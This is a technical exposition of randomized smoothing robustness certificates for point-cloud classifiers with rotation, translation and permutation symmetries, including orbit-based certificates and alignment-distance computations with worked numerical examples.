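# Randomized smoothing certificates for classifiers with known symmetries

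## Background: smoothing certificates, groups and orbits

Randomized smoothing is a statistical method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's prediction. The proof uses only how often the classifier gives the same answer when random noise is added to the input. Classifiers of spatial data are often also built to give the same output when the input is rotated, since a molecule, for example, keeps its chemical properties when it turns in space. Certificates for classifiers with known symmetries combine the symmetry with the noise statistics, and so prove robustness for more inputs than the noise statistics alone allow. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) was the first paper to study this combination.

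An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier return a different class. Many defences held up against the attacks of their day and then failed against stronger ones, which led Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, to look for guarantees that hold whatever the attacker does. Such a guarantee, called a robustness certificate, is a proof that the prediction is the same for every input in some set around the given one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that no attack within the certified set can succeed, but a prediction without a certificate may still be stable.

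A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class with a probability of 0.75 for every input. This classifier is useless, but every input gets a certificate.

The inputs are point clouds of N points with D coordinates each, such as the points that a laser scanner records on the surface of a car (D = 3). The clean input is an N × D matrix X with one point per row. The attacker replaces X with X' = X + Δ, where the perturbation Δ is a matrix of the same shape. Its size ||Δ|| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the Euclidean length of Δ written as one long vector. The noise argument would work just as well with vectors, but the matrix form is useful for the symmetries because a rotation mixes the columns and a reordering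 of the points permutes the rows.

### The Gaussian certificate

Let g be the base classifier, typically a neural network, though the method accepts any function from matrices to classes. Add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every coordinate of X, run g on the noisy copy, and repeat. The smoothed classifier f returns the class that g gives most often. Write y* for that class at the clean input and p for the probability that g returns y* on a noisy copy of X, the clean probability. (Cohen and colleagues use the two letters the other way round, f for the base classifier and g for the smoothed one.)

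The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier f. Smoothing helps because the Gaussian distributions of noisy copies of X and X' largely overlap when Δ is small compared with σ, so the frequencies of g's answers cannot differ much between them. More noise lowers accuracy, however, because g must classify noisier inputs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67% for the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00. Only the classifier with σ = 1.00 had any predictions certified out to a radius of 3.

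Their theorem, in its simplest form, is this. If p > 1/2 and

||Δ|| < σΦ⁻¹(p),

then f(X + Δ) = f(X). Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function: Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The number σΦ⁻¹(p) is the certified radius. It grows with the noise level and with the consistency of g's answers, and neither N nor D appears in it.

To prove it, let p' be the probability that g returns y* on noisy copies of X'. If p' exceeds 1/2, then y* is still the most frequent class at X', so it is enough to find a lower bound on p' that exceeds 1/2. Since almost nothing is known about g except p, the proof considers every classifier that returns y* with probability at least p at X, and finds the one that returns y* least often at X', called the worst-case classifier. If the worst-case classifier returns y* with probability above 1/2 at X',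 then so does g.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 for hypothesis testing, identifies the worst-case classifier. Let μ and μ' be the densities of the noisy copies of X and X'. The worst-case classifier returns y* exactly on the region S where the likelihood ratio μ'(Z)/μ(Z) is at most some threshold κ, with κ chosen so that S has probability p under μ. Among all regions with probability p under μ, S has the smallest probability under μ'.

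This follows from an exchange argument. Let A be the region where a competing classifier returns y*. Under μ, S has probability exactly p and A has probability at least p, so the part of A outside S has at least as much probability as the part of S outside A. Each unit of probability under μ corresponds to more than κ units under μ' outside S, and to at most κ units inside S. The part of A outside S therefore also has at least as much probability under μ' as the part of S outside A. Hence A has at least as much probability under μ' as S, and no competitor does worse than S.

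For two Gaussians with the same σ the squared terms in Z cancel, and the ratio is

μ'(Z)/μ(Z) = exp( (⟨Z − X, Δ⟩ − ||Δ||²/2) / σ² ),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It depends on Z only through ⟨Z − X, Δ⟩. The boundary of S is therefore flat, a hyperplane at right angles to Δ.

The rest is one-dimensional. Let u = ⟨Z − X, Δ⟩/||Δ||, the distance by which the noisy copy lies from X in the direction of Δ. For noisy copies of X, u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so S must be the region u ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p). For noisy copies of X' the mean of u is ||Δ||, and the probability of the same region is smaller:

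p' ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ||Δ||/σ ).

The right-hand side exceeds 1/2 exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, that is, when ||Δ|| < σΦ⁻¹(p). This radius is called tight because the flat worst-case classifier is a possible g, so no larger radius can be proved from p alone.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.842 and the certified radius is 0.42. A perturbation of size 0.3 leaves the worst-case probability at 0.60, and one of size 0.5 lowers it to 0.44, below one half. The radius limits the norm of the perturbation to the whole cloud. An attacker could move a single point by 0.42, or move each of 1,024 points, the size of the clouds in Schuchardt and Günnemann's experiments, by 0.013.

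A sharper version of the theorem also uses the probability q of the runner-up class, and certifies the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With q = 0.1, the radius in the same example is 0.53. When q is unknown, substituting its upper bound 1 − p gives back the simple formula.

How far the certified radius falls short of the true radius depends on g. For a two-class linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues proved that the certified radius equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. They also constructed a case where the certified radius is finite but the true radius is infinite, and the running numbers can be used to build an example. Let the input be a single number, and let g return class B between −0.127 and 0.127 and class A everywhere else. At the input 0, noise with σ = 0.5 lands in the interval with probability 0.2, so p = 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.42. The probability of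 landing in the interval is highest at 0, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

### Estimating p by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running g on n noisy copies of the input and counting how many times, k, it returns the class in question. They first pick that class from a separate batch of 100 copies, because choosing the class and estimating its probability from the same sample would bias the estimate upwards. They then compute a lower confidence bound, which lies below the true p with probability at least 1 − α over the random draws. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it computes the certified radius from the formula, with the bound in place of p. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. Their experiments use α = 0.001, so for each input the procedure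 has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a radius within which the prediction can change.

The standard bound, due to Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p at which k or more agreeing answers would occur with probability α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that this bound is conservative and gives an optimal randomized replacement.

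Sampling reduces the certified radius in two ways. First, the bound lies below the observed frequency, by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Second, even if all n answers agree, the bound is only α^(1/n), so no certified radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the numbers are as follows.

| Noisy copies n | Lower bound on p if 80% of answers agree | Certified radius | Largest possible radius (all answers agree) |
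|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.758 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.787 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.796 | 0.41 | 1.91 |

Between the second row and the third, using ten times as many samples increases the certified radius by 0.01 in the typical case and the maximum certifiable radius by 0.31. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 220,000.

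The sampling takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture with 100,000 samples, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that the full set of 50,000 pictures takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Later work often uses far fewer samples. Schuchardt and Günnemann take 10,000 per confidence bound, while Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 per picture in their main comparison and still consider that too much computation for deployment. The sampling does not affect the geometry of the certificate, so it is simplest to treat p as known and replace it with the confidence bound at the end.

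### Groups, orbits and invariance

A group is a set of transformations that one can chain and undo. Formally, it is a set T with an associative operation that combines any two elements t and t' into an element t·t' of T. T contains an identity element e, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every t has an inverse t⁻¹ with t·t⁻¹ = e. A group action maps each t and each input X to an input t∘X, so that e∘X = X and applying t' and then t has the same effect as applying t·t'.

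Three groups matter for point clouds. The planar cloud with points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) illustrates how each group acts.

| Group | Action on X | Example | All the results together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | Add the same vector b to every row | b = (3, 1) gives (3, 1), (5, 1), (3, 2) | The same triangle, unturned, at every position in the plane |
| Rotations about the origin | Multiply every row by the same rotation matrix R | A quarter turn anticlockwise gives (0, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 0) | A closed loop of clouds, one for each angle |
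| Permutations | Reorder the rows | Swapping the first two rows gives (2, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) | Six matrices, one for each order of three points |

The last column lists the orbits. The orbit of X is the set of all t∘X with t in the group. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as everything one can reach from X by applying every possible action. Two orbits of the same group are either identical or disjoint. If they share a cloud, group elements and their inverses take any member of one orbit to the shared cloud and then to any member of the other, so the two orbits are the same. The orbits therefore partition the input space.

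A classifier g is invariant under a group if g(t∘X) = g(X) for every transformation t in the group and every input X, which means it assigns a single class to each orbit. Invariance is often easy to build in. For example, a network that first subtracts the average point from every row is invariant to translation whatever its weights are, because the subtraction turns every translated copy of a cloud into the same matrix. A model for point clouds should also be invariant to permutations, because the order in which a scanner lists the points is arbitrary.

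The definition is exact and global. It applies to shifts of any size and at every input, including the noisy copies that smoothing feeds to g.

### What a ball leaves out

The Gaussian certificate uses none of this. Its certified region is a ball around X, which treats all directions alike. If the attacker shifts the whole cloud by a vector b, every row of Δ equals b, so ||Δ|| = √N·||b||. For the three-point cloud with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, a shift of length 0.25 gives ||Δ|| = 0.43, which is outside the ball of radius 0.42. The shift by (3, 1) in the table gives ||Δ|| = 5.48, thirteen times the radius, and the lower bound on p' is practically zero. The certificate covers only smaller shifts for larger clouds, because the factor √N grows. With 1,024 points, a ball of the same radius excludes every shift longer than 0.013. Cullen and colleagues point out more generally that norm-based threat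 models are unlikely to cover attacks by rotation or translation.

If g is invariant under translations, though, its output on the shifted cloud is the same as on the original, at any distance. The certificate fails to cover inputs where the base classifier's output cannot change.

The derivation shows where the loss comes from. When Δ is a shift by b, ⟨Z − X, Δ⟩ equals N times the dot product of b with the displacement of the cloud's average point. The worst-case classifier for a shift therefore chooses between y* and another class based only on how far the average point has moved along b. A translation-invariant classifier cannot do this, so the radius of 0.42 protects against a g that the known symmetry has already ruled out.

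An obvious repair is to enlarge the certified region to include every shifted copy of its members. Because the certificate is for f, this requires f to be invariant. We only know that g is invariant, and f averages g over noise that may not respect the symmetry.

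## When smoothing preserves a classifier's invariance

With Gaussian noise of equal variance on every coordinate, rotating, reflecting, translating or reordering the points before adding the noise gives the same distribution as doing so afterwards. So if the base classifier g is invariant to one of these transformations, the smoothed classifier f is too, as Schuchardt and Günnemann prove in their first theorem. With other symmetries or other noise, f may not be invariant even when g is exactly invariant.

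The theorem concerns two groups. The Euclidean group E(D) contains every distance-preserving map of D-dimensional space. Each map rotates or reflects all the points together and then shifts them by a common vector b, so it takes X to XAᵀ + 1bᵀ, where A is an orthogonal matrix (AᵀA = I) and 1 is a column of N ones. The permutation group S(N) contains the reorderings of the rows, which take X to PX for a permutation matrix P. If g is invariant under a subgroup T of E(D) or S(N), then f is invariant under T too. T can be a small subgroup, and for scans of cars, which stand on their wheels, it might contain only the rotations about the vertical axis.

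### Why the class probabilities stay the same

Write a noisy copy of X as X + E, where E is the matrix of Gaussian noise. Applying a Euclidean map t to the noisy copy gives

t∘(X + E) = XAᵀ + 1bᵀ + EAᵀ = t∘X + EAᵀ.

The result is the transformed cloud plus turned noise. The density of E depends only on ||E||, and multiplying by Aᵀ changes neither this norm nor any volume, so EAᵀ has the same distribution as E. Hence t∘X + E, a noisy copy of the transformed cloud, has the same distribution as t∘(X + E). For every class y,

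Pr[g(t∘X + E) = y] = Pr[g(t∘(X + E)) = y] = Pr[g(X + E) = y].

The second equality holds because g is invariant at the noisy copy X + E. Each class therefore has the same probability at X and t∘X, so the most frequent class is also the same. For a reordering, PE replaces EAᵀ, and PE has the same distribution as E because it contains the same independent entries in a different order.

In the planar cloud with points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), suppose the noise moves the second point by (0.3, −0.1). After a quarter turn of the cloud, the matching noise moves that point by (0.1, 0.3). Both displacements have a squared length of 0.1, so they are equally likely.

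Besides establishing the theorem, the proof shows that the clean probability p, and therefore the certified radius, is the same for every member of an orbit. This holds for the exact f, but a program that estimates p from 10,000 noisy copies draws different noise for X and for t∘X. Its two counts can therefore differ by chance, and it may abstain on one cloud but not the other.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) proved in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that smoothing by majority vote preserves a classifier's invariance on any input space if the noise distribution around t∘X equals the noise distribution around X after t has acted on it. This condition is not necessary, since a g that returns the same class everywhere stays invariant under any noise.

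### Symmetries that the noise destroys

Rescaling fails the condition. Suppose g(cX) = g(X) for every c > 0. A noisy copy of cX is cX + E = c(X + E/c), which g classifies the same way as X + E/c. Shrinking the cloud to half its size therefore has the same effect as doubling the noise.

Smoothing can break a classifier's invariance to scale. Let the input be a single point in the plane, and let the base classifier g return class A when both coordinates are positive and class B otherwise. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so g is invariant to scale. With σ = 0.5, the probability of class A under the noise is Φ(2)² = 0.96 at (1, 1) but only Φ(0.5)² = 0.48 at (0.25, 0.25), where the smoothed classifier f returns B. Scaling every cloud to a standard size before adding the noise would make the whole pipeline invariant to scale, but the certificate would then apply to perturbations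 of the standardized cloud, not the original.

Noise that is stronger in some coordinates than in others causes a similar problem for rotations. Smoothing preserves translation invariance for any noise whose distribution does not depend on X, because shifting a cloud does not affect the noise. Rotating the cloud, however, changes the direction of the noise relative to it. As an extreme case, suppose the noise acts only on the horizontal coordinate, with σ = 0.5, and g returns A when the point lies within distance 1 of the origin. At (0.95, 0) the noise moves the point along the radius, and A has probability 0.54. At (0, 0.95) it moves the point sideways, which always takes it farther from the origin, and A has probability 0.47. A quarter turn therefore changes the answer of f, although g is invariant to rotation.

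The same condition determines the result for the other combinations. The last row follows the overview by Schuchardt and colleagues, who list uniform and Laplace noise as suitable for translations and permutations.

| Noise | Preserves translation invariance | Preserves permutation invariance | Preserves rotation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal strength everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
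| Gaussian, strength differs between axes | Yes | Yes | Only for special turns, such as half turns |
| Gaussian, strength differs between points | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform or Laplace, equal strength everywhere | Yes | Yes | Only for turns that map axes to axes |

Images need a separate check because rotating a picture is not the same as rotating its matrix of pixel values. A quarter turn of a square image only moves pixel values to new positions, so it is a permutation of the pixels and the theorem applies. The same holds for a cyclic shift, in which the columns that leave on one side return on the other. An ordinary shift is not a permutation because it discards pixels at one edge and fills in new ones at the other.

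Rotating an image by 30 degrees requires interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. Averaging reduces the noise. For example, a half-pixel shift that averages two neighbours lowers the standard deviation of the noise from σ to 0.71σ and correlates the noise in adjacent pixels. Rotating a noisy image therefore gives a different distribution from adding noise to a rotated image, so the proof fails.

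The base classifier usually loses its exact invariance at the same point. Rotation-equivariant convolutions, which are network layers whose output turns along with their input, are exact for images on a continuous plane but approximate on a pixel grid, according to *A Regularization-Guided Equivariant Approach for Image Restoration* (2025). *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) derives an error for one such layer that depends on the grid spacing. The error can be large in practice. *GC-LIF* (2026) tested trained networks designed for the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, with and without reflections, and found that predictions agreed on only 58% to 72% of rotated inputs.

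### Building an invariant point cloud model

The proof needs g(t∘Z) = g(Z) for every t in the group and almost every noisy copy Z. Training on rotated examples does not achieve this. *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics* (2026) compares networks that forecast physical motion. In its tests, such training reduced the inconsistency between coordinate frames but did not remove it, while networks with the symmetry built in were consistent to numerical precision. "Provably invariant" therefore means that the architecture is proven invariant for any values of the weights.

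Schuchardt and Günnemann started from two standard networks, PointNet and DGCNN. PointNet applies the same layers to each point separately and then takes the maximum of each feature over all points. DGCNN also combines each point's features with those of its 20 nearest neighbours before taking the maximum. The maximum does not depend on the order of the points, so both networks are invariant to permutations. Centring the cloud inside g adds translation invariance.

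Rotation invariance takes more work. For the centred cloud X, the D × D matrix XᵀX describes how widely the points spread in each direction. Its eigenvectors, the principal components, are perpendicular axes. If V is the matrix with these axes as columns, XV contains the points' coordinates along them. A rotated cloud XRᵀ has the axes RV, and since RᵀR = I, its coordinates are XRᵀRV = XV, the same as for the original cloud.

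The axes are not unique, though, because the negative of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector. In three dimensions there are eight choices of signs, and a numerical solver returns one of them. *A general framework for rotation invariant point cloud analysis* (2024) points out that the solver's choice varies with the rotation of the input. If g used only the returned pose, it would not be invariant.

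EnsPointNet and EnsDGCNN, the ensemble versions of the two networks, therefore run on all the poses and average the class scores. If the three eigenvalues are clearly different, the program sorts the axes by eigenvalue and makes eight passes, one for each choice of signs. If two eigenvalues agree to within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ or an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the order of the axes is also unreliable, so the program runs all six orders with all eight sign choices, for 48 passes. Rotating the cloud only changes which pose comes first, so the average stays the same. During training each cloud appears in a single pose with random signs and order, so the invariance comes entirely from averaging at test time.

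AttnPointNet follows *Endowing Deep 3D Models with Rotation Invariance Based on Principal Component Analysis* (2019). It encodes each pose separately, then combines the encodings with a self-attention layer, where they weight one another, and an order-independent sum. To save memory, Schuchardt and Günnemann kept only the four of eight sign choices that give proper rotations. This changes the symmetry group, because a cloud and its mirror image have the same eight poses. EnsPointNet, which uses all eight, therefore gives both the same class, while AttnPointNet can give them different classes. For molecules whose mirror images behave differently, EnsPointNet would have too much invariance.

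Running the network once per pose multiplies the computation needed for smoothing. With eight poses, using 1,000 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 to bound p requires 88,000 network evaluations per cloud. On one GPU, this took 1.6 seconds for EnsPointNet on 3D shapes and 25 seconds for EnsDGCNN.

A single well-defined pose would need only one pass. *Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization* (2025) fixes the signs of the axes with a rule computed from the cloud itself. *LexiCan* (Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) avoids principal components. It runs the vertical axis through the point farthest from the centre, lists the other points by their angle around that axis, and starts the list at the position that gives the lexicographically smallest sequence. If several points are equally far from the centre, it tries each one and keeps the smallest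 result. This takes 0.8 milliseconds for a cloud of 1,024 points, or about 8 seconds for 10,000 noisy copies. ASUN, an earlier method that detects the cloud's symmetries and aligns it accordingly, takes 1.9 seconds per cloud, or more than five hours for the same 10,000 copies.

### Ties, jumps and rounding

Averaging over the eight or 48 poses does not guarantee invariance when eigenvalues repeat. For example, the square with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) has the same spread in all directions, so every direction is an eigenvector. The same is true after a turn by 45 degrees, and a solver that receives the same matrix for both clouds returns the same axes. The first cloud then has its corners on the axes and the second has them on the diagonals. No change of signs or order takes one to the other, so their averaged scores can differ. Sanchez and colleagues also note that averaging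 over several principal-component poses does not fully resolve repeated eigenvalues.

Smoothing removes most of this problem. A noisy copy of the square has two exactly equal eigenvalues with probability zero, so failures in that case don't change the class probabilities. The remaining problem is numerical, since a rounding error in the matrix can rotate the computed axes by a large angle when two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

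A pose computation can be far from invariant as a program even when the method has a proof of invariance. Sanchez and colleagues rotated molecules at random and measured the average distance that atoms must move to turn one canonical form into the other. For three-dimensional molecules from the QM9 database, the mean error was 0.89 ångström with principal components, 0.04 with ASUN and about 0.000002 with LexiCan. On QM-sym, a collection of symmetric molecules, principal components failed on 99.9% of the tests and ASUN on 43.8%, despite ASUN's proof, while LexiCan never failed. The principal-component method in this comparison uses a single pose without fixing the signs, so its results do not apply to EnsPointNet's averages. LexiCan depends on a numerical tolerance for ties, and a larger tolerance can give different canonical forms to rotated copies of one cloud.

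Canonical poses can also change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, proved that no continuous choice of pose exists for rotations of clouds with at least D points in D dimensions, where D is two or more. The same is true of permutations of two or more points in two or more dimensions. Translations do allow a continuous choice, because centring is continuous. For example, one rule for rotations turns a planar cloud until its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. Moving that point from (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0) rotates the rest of the cloud by 180 degrees in the canonical pose.

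A jump in the pose does not affect the certificate if g computes the pose from the noisy cloud, because the Gaussian certificate holds for every function g, continuous or not. Computing the pose before adding noise would be a mistake, since a tiny perturbation could then move the standardized cloud far outside the certified ball.

Jumps can still make g's outputs less consistent and so lower p. Dym and colleagues compared ways of making a small network invariant to permutations, testing them on handwritten digits represented as 100 points each. Sorting the points by horizontal coordinate, a discontinuous method, gave 85.6% accuracy. A continuous method, which averages over orderings with weights that vary smoothly with the points, reached 88.7% with 25 random orderings per digit but only 74.2% with one. For rotations in three dimensions, their continuous construction needs up to N(N − 1)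 poses for N points, which is more than a million when N = 1,024.

Subsampling inside a model can also break permutation invariance. If g keeps the first 512 rows, or draws row numbers with a fixed seed, reordering the cloud changes which points it keeps. Fresh random draws at each call are acceptable, because the chosen subset then has the same distribution for every row order, so the class probabilities don't depend on the order. The draws must be independent between calls. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes a classifier that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 afterwards, for which smoothing produces false certificates. Schuchardt and Günnemann subsample their clouds once, in preprocessing, so the certified input X is the cloud of 1,024 points and the issue does not arise.

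Rounding can break invariance even in a correct architecture. In *GC-LIF*, whose units fire when a sum crosses a threshold, rotating the input changes the order in which the computer adds the terms, so a unit very close to the threshold can fire in one orientation but not the other. Rounding can similarly change the output of any classifier near a decision boundary. It can also make the black-box certificate wrong. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* constructs a simple classifier that gets wrong certificates from ordinary computer arithmetic, and proposes a sound procedure.

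### The price of approximate invariance

If the smoothed classifier is not invariant, the certificate still holds on the ball around X, but it may not hold on the transformed copies of the ball that the symmetry would add.

The loss there is easy to calculate for a fixed Euclidean map or reordering t. Let δ be the probability that g gives different answers on a noisy copy Z of X and on t∘Z. Then g returns y* on t∘Z with probability at least p − δ. The function that takes Z to g(t∘Z) is itself a classifier, so the Gaussian certificate applies to it with p − δ in place of p. It follows that f returns y* at t∘(X + Δ) whenever

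||Δ|| < σΦ⁻¹(p − δ).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the radius is 0.42 when δ = 0, 0.40 when δ = 0.01, 0.26 when δ = 0.1 and 0 when δ = 0.3. Rounding errors that affect one noisy copy in a million are therefore negligible. But a network whose prediction changes on 28% of noisy copies when they are rotated, the lowest rate in the *GC-LIF* tests of eight rotations, would need p above 0.78 to get any certificate at the rotated inputs.

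The difficulty is that δ depends on t, and the attacker chooses t. For the four quarter turns of an image, one can estimate δ for each turn by sampling. But a point cloud has infinitely many rotations, and *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics* warns that an average error over random rotations can hide a sensitive one. The paper also reports the largest error among 1,000 random rotations, but this does not bound the error at other rotations.

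## Certifying by alignment: the orbit-based certificate

If the smoothed classifier f returns y* at every input within distance r of X, and f is invariant to rotations, then f also returns y* at every rotated copy of those inputs. Schuchardt and Günnemann call the certificate they build on this observation orbit-based. Testing a perturbed input X' means looking for a rotation that brings it within r of X. If one exists, the prediction at X' is y*.

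Their second theorem states this for any group and any region. Let f be invariant under a group T, and let B be a set of inputs on which f provably returns y*. Then f also returns y* on B̃, the union of the orbits of B's members.

The proof is one line. Any X' in B̃ has the form t∘Z for some Z in B and some t in T, so

f(X') = f(t∘Z) = f(Z) = y*.

The second equality holds because f is invariant, and the third because Z lies in B. If g is invariant to Euclidean maps, reorderings or any composition of them, then f is too, provided the Gaussian noise has the same variance in every coordinate.

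Certifying the larger region requires no extra samples and adds no risk of error, because whenever the confidence bound on p is correct, the theorem holds for all members of B̃ at once.

### Regions from other certification methods

The proof holds for a region B of any shape, obtained by any method. B could come from a white-box certificate, which analyses a network's weights and needs no noise. In that case f is the network itself, and only the network needs to be invariant. For point clouds, however, Schuchardt and colleagues reported in 2023 that specialised certification procedures covered only the PointNet architecture, and that none existed for models with continuous symmetries such as rotation. Smoothing was therefore the only way to obtain B for a rotation-invariant network.

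Many certificates for graph neural networks guarantee that the prediction stays the same when a limited number of edges are added or deleted. Such a network ignores the numbering of the nodes, so the theorem extends the guarantee to every renumbered version of the altered graph. The guarantee then covers all graphs within a given graph edit distance, the smallest number of edge changes needed under any renumbering. It holds even though deciding whether this distance is below a given limit is NP-hard.

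The same is true of point clouds. Certifying X just requires computing r, and alignment is needed only to check whether a particular X' lies in the region.

### The alignment distance

For the Gaussian certificate, B is the ball of radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p) around X, and a single number decides whether X' belongs to B̃. This is the alignment distance

d(X, X') = min ||t∘X' − X||, with the minimum over all t in T.

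X' lies in B̃ exactly when the alignment distance d(X, X') is below r. If d(X, X') < r, the minimizing t takes X' to a point Z in the ball, so X' = t⁻¹∘Z is in the orbit of Z. Conversely, if X' = t∘Z for some Z in the ball, then t⁻¹ takes X' to Z, so d(X, X') < r. The alignment distance never exceeds ||Δ||, because the identity is one of the allowed transformations. Schuchardt and colleagues call it the action-induced distance.

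**Translations.** The transformation adds a vector b to every row, so the task is to choose b so that ||Δ + 1bᵀ|| is as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives b = −Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average row of Δ. Subtracting the average leaves

d(X, X')² = ||Δ||² − N||Δ̄||².

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the radius is 0.42. Moving two points on a line from X = (0, 1) to X' = (5, 6.2) is a perturbation of (5, 5.2), whose norm of 7.21 is seventeen times the radius. Subtracting the average, 5.1, leaves (−0.1, 0.1), whose norm of 0.14 is within the radius, so the prediction at X' is certified. The remaining norm comes only from the change in the gap between the points, from 1 to 1.2.

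**Rotations.** For a rotation matrix R, expanding the square gives

||X'Rᵀ − X||² = ||X'||² + ||X||² − 2 tr(RM), where M = X'ᵀX.

Only the trace depends on R, so the best rotation maximizes it. The D × D matrix M has a singular value decomposition USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries s₁ ≥ … ≥ s_D ≥ 0. Then tr(RM) = tr(WS) = Σᵢ sᵢWᵢᵢ, where W = VᵀRU. Since W is orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when W is the identity, which gives R = VUᵀ.

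This R may be a reflection, with determinant −1. In that case W must also have determinant −1 for R to be a rotation, and the best choice is to flip the sign of its last diagonal entry, which multiplies the smallest singular value. In the plane this is easy to check. A 2 × 2 orthogonal matrix with determinant −1 has diagonal entries c and −c, so the sum is c(s₁ − s₂), which is at most s₁ − s₂. *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (2019) proves the general case with linear algebra alone, and *Camera Pose Revisited* (2026) gives another elementary proof. The alignment distance is then

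d(X, X')² = ||X||² + ||X'||² − 2(s₁ + … + s_{D−1} ± s_D),

with a minus sign when VUᵀ is a reflection.

For the planar cloud with points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), suppose the attacker rotates the cloud by a quarter turn and also pushes the second point outwards by 0.1, so that X' has the points (0, 0), (0, 2.1) and (−1, 0). The raw distance is 3.23. The singular values of M are 4.2 and 1, and VUᵀ is a rotation, so d² = 5 + 5.41 − 2 × 5.2 = 0.01. The alignment distance is therefore 0.1, the size of the push.

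**Rotations and reflections.** If g is also invariant to reflections, R may be any orthogonal matrix, and VUᵀ is the best choice whatever its determinant. The correction matters when g is invariant only to rotations. For example, mirroring the same cloud left to right gives (0, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The singular values are 4 and 1, and VUᵀ is a reflection. Without the correction, the computed distance is 0, and a program would wrongly certify the mirror image. With the correction, the distance is 2, far outside the radius. The uncorrected formula is valid for EnsPointNet, which is also invariant to reflections, but not for AttnPointNet.

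**Rotations and translations.** For any fixed rotation R, the best translation makes the averages of the two clouds coincide, so we can subtract each cloud's average from its points and then solve the rotation problem.

**Permutations.** Reordering the rows of X' pairs each of its points with a different point of X. The squared distance is then the sum of the squared distances within the N pairs. There are N! possible pairings, a number with 2,640 digits for 1,024 points, but the Hungarian algorithm (Kuhn, 1955) finds the one with the smallest sum in time that grows roughly as N³. Its input is the table of squared distances between every point of X' and every point of X.

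Let X have rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and let X' have rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 0). With the rows in this order, the squared distance between X and X' is 1.01 + 1 = 2.01, so the distance is about 1.42. Swapping the rows of X' reduces the squared distance to 0 + 0.01, a distance of 0.1. At radius 0.42, the orbit-based certificate therefore covers X' but the ball certificate does not.

The group must match the symmetries that g has, and a larger group gives a smaller distance. The table shows each computation on the same pair. X is the three-point cloud, and X' is X rotated by a quarter turn and then shifted by (3, 1), which gives the points (3, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 1).

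| Symmetry of g | Computation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Norm of Δ | 4.90 |
| Translations | Subtract the average row of Δ | 2.58 |
| Rotations | Singular value decomposition with the determinant correction | 4.68 |
| Rotations and reflections | The same without the correction | 4.37 |
| Permutations | Hungarian algorithm | 4.47 |
| Rotations and translations | Centre both clouds, then solve for the rotation | 0 |

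Rotation invariance alone hardly helps here, because the group contains only rotations about the origin and the attacker has moved the point cloud away from the origin.

### Reordering and rotating together

A point cloud classifier usually ignores both the order of the points and the orientation of the cloud, so the minimum is over permutations, rotations and shifts together. Centring still gives the best shift. The singular value decomposition gives the best rotation if the matching is known, and the Hungarian algorithm gives the best matching if the rotation is known. Finding both at once is harder, and is known as point cloud registration.

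Alternating between the two steps until nothing changes can stop before reaching the smallest distance. Let X be the rectangle with corners (±2, ±1) and X' its quarter turn, with corners (±1, ±2). With no initial rotation, the Hungarian algorithm pairs the corners that lie in the same quadrant. The best rotation for this pairing is no rotation, so the method stops at a distance of 2.83, although a quarter turn would reduce the distance to 0.

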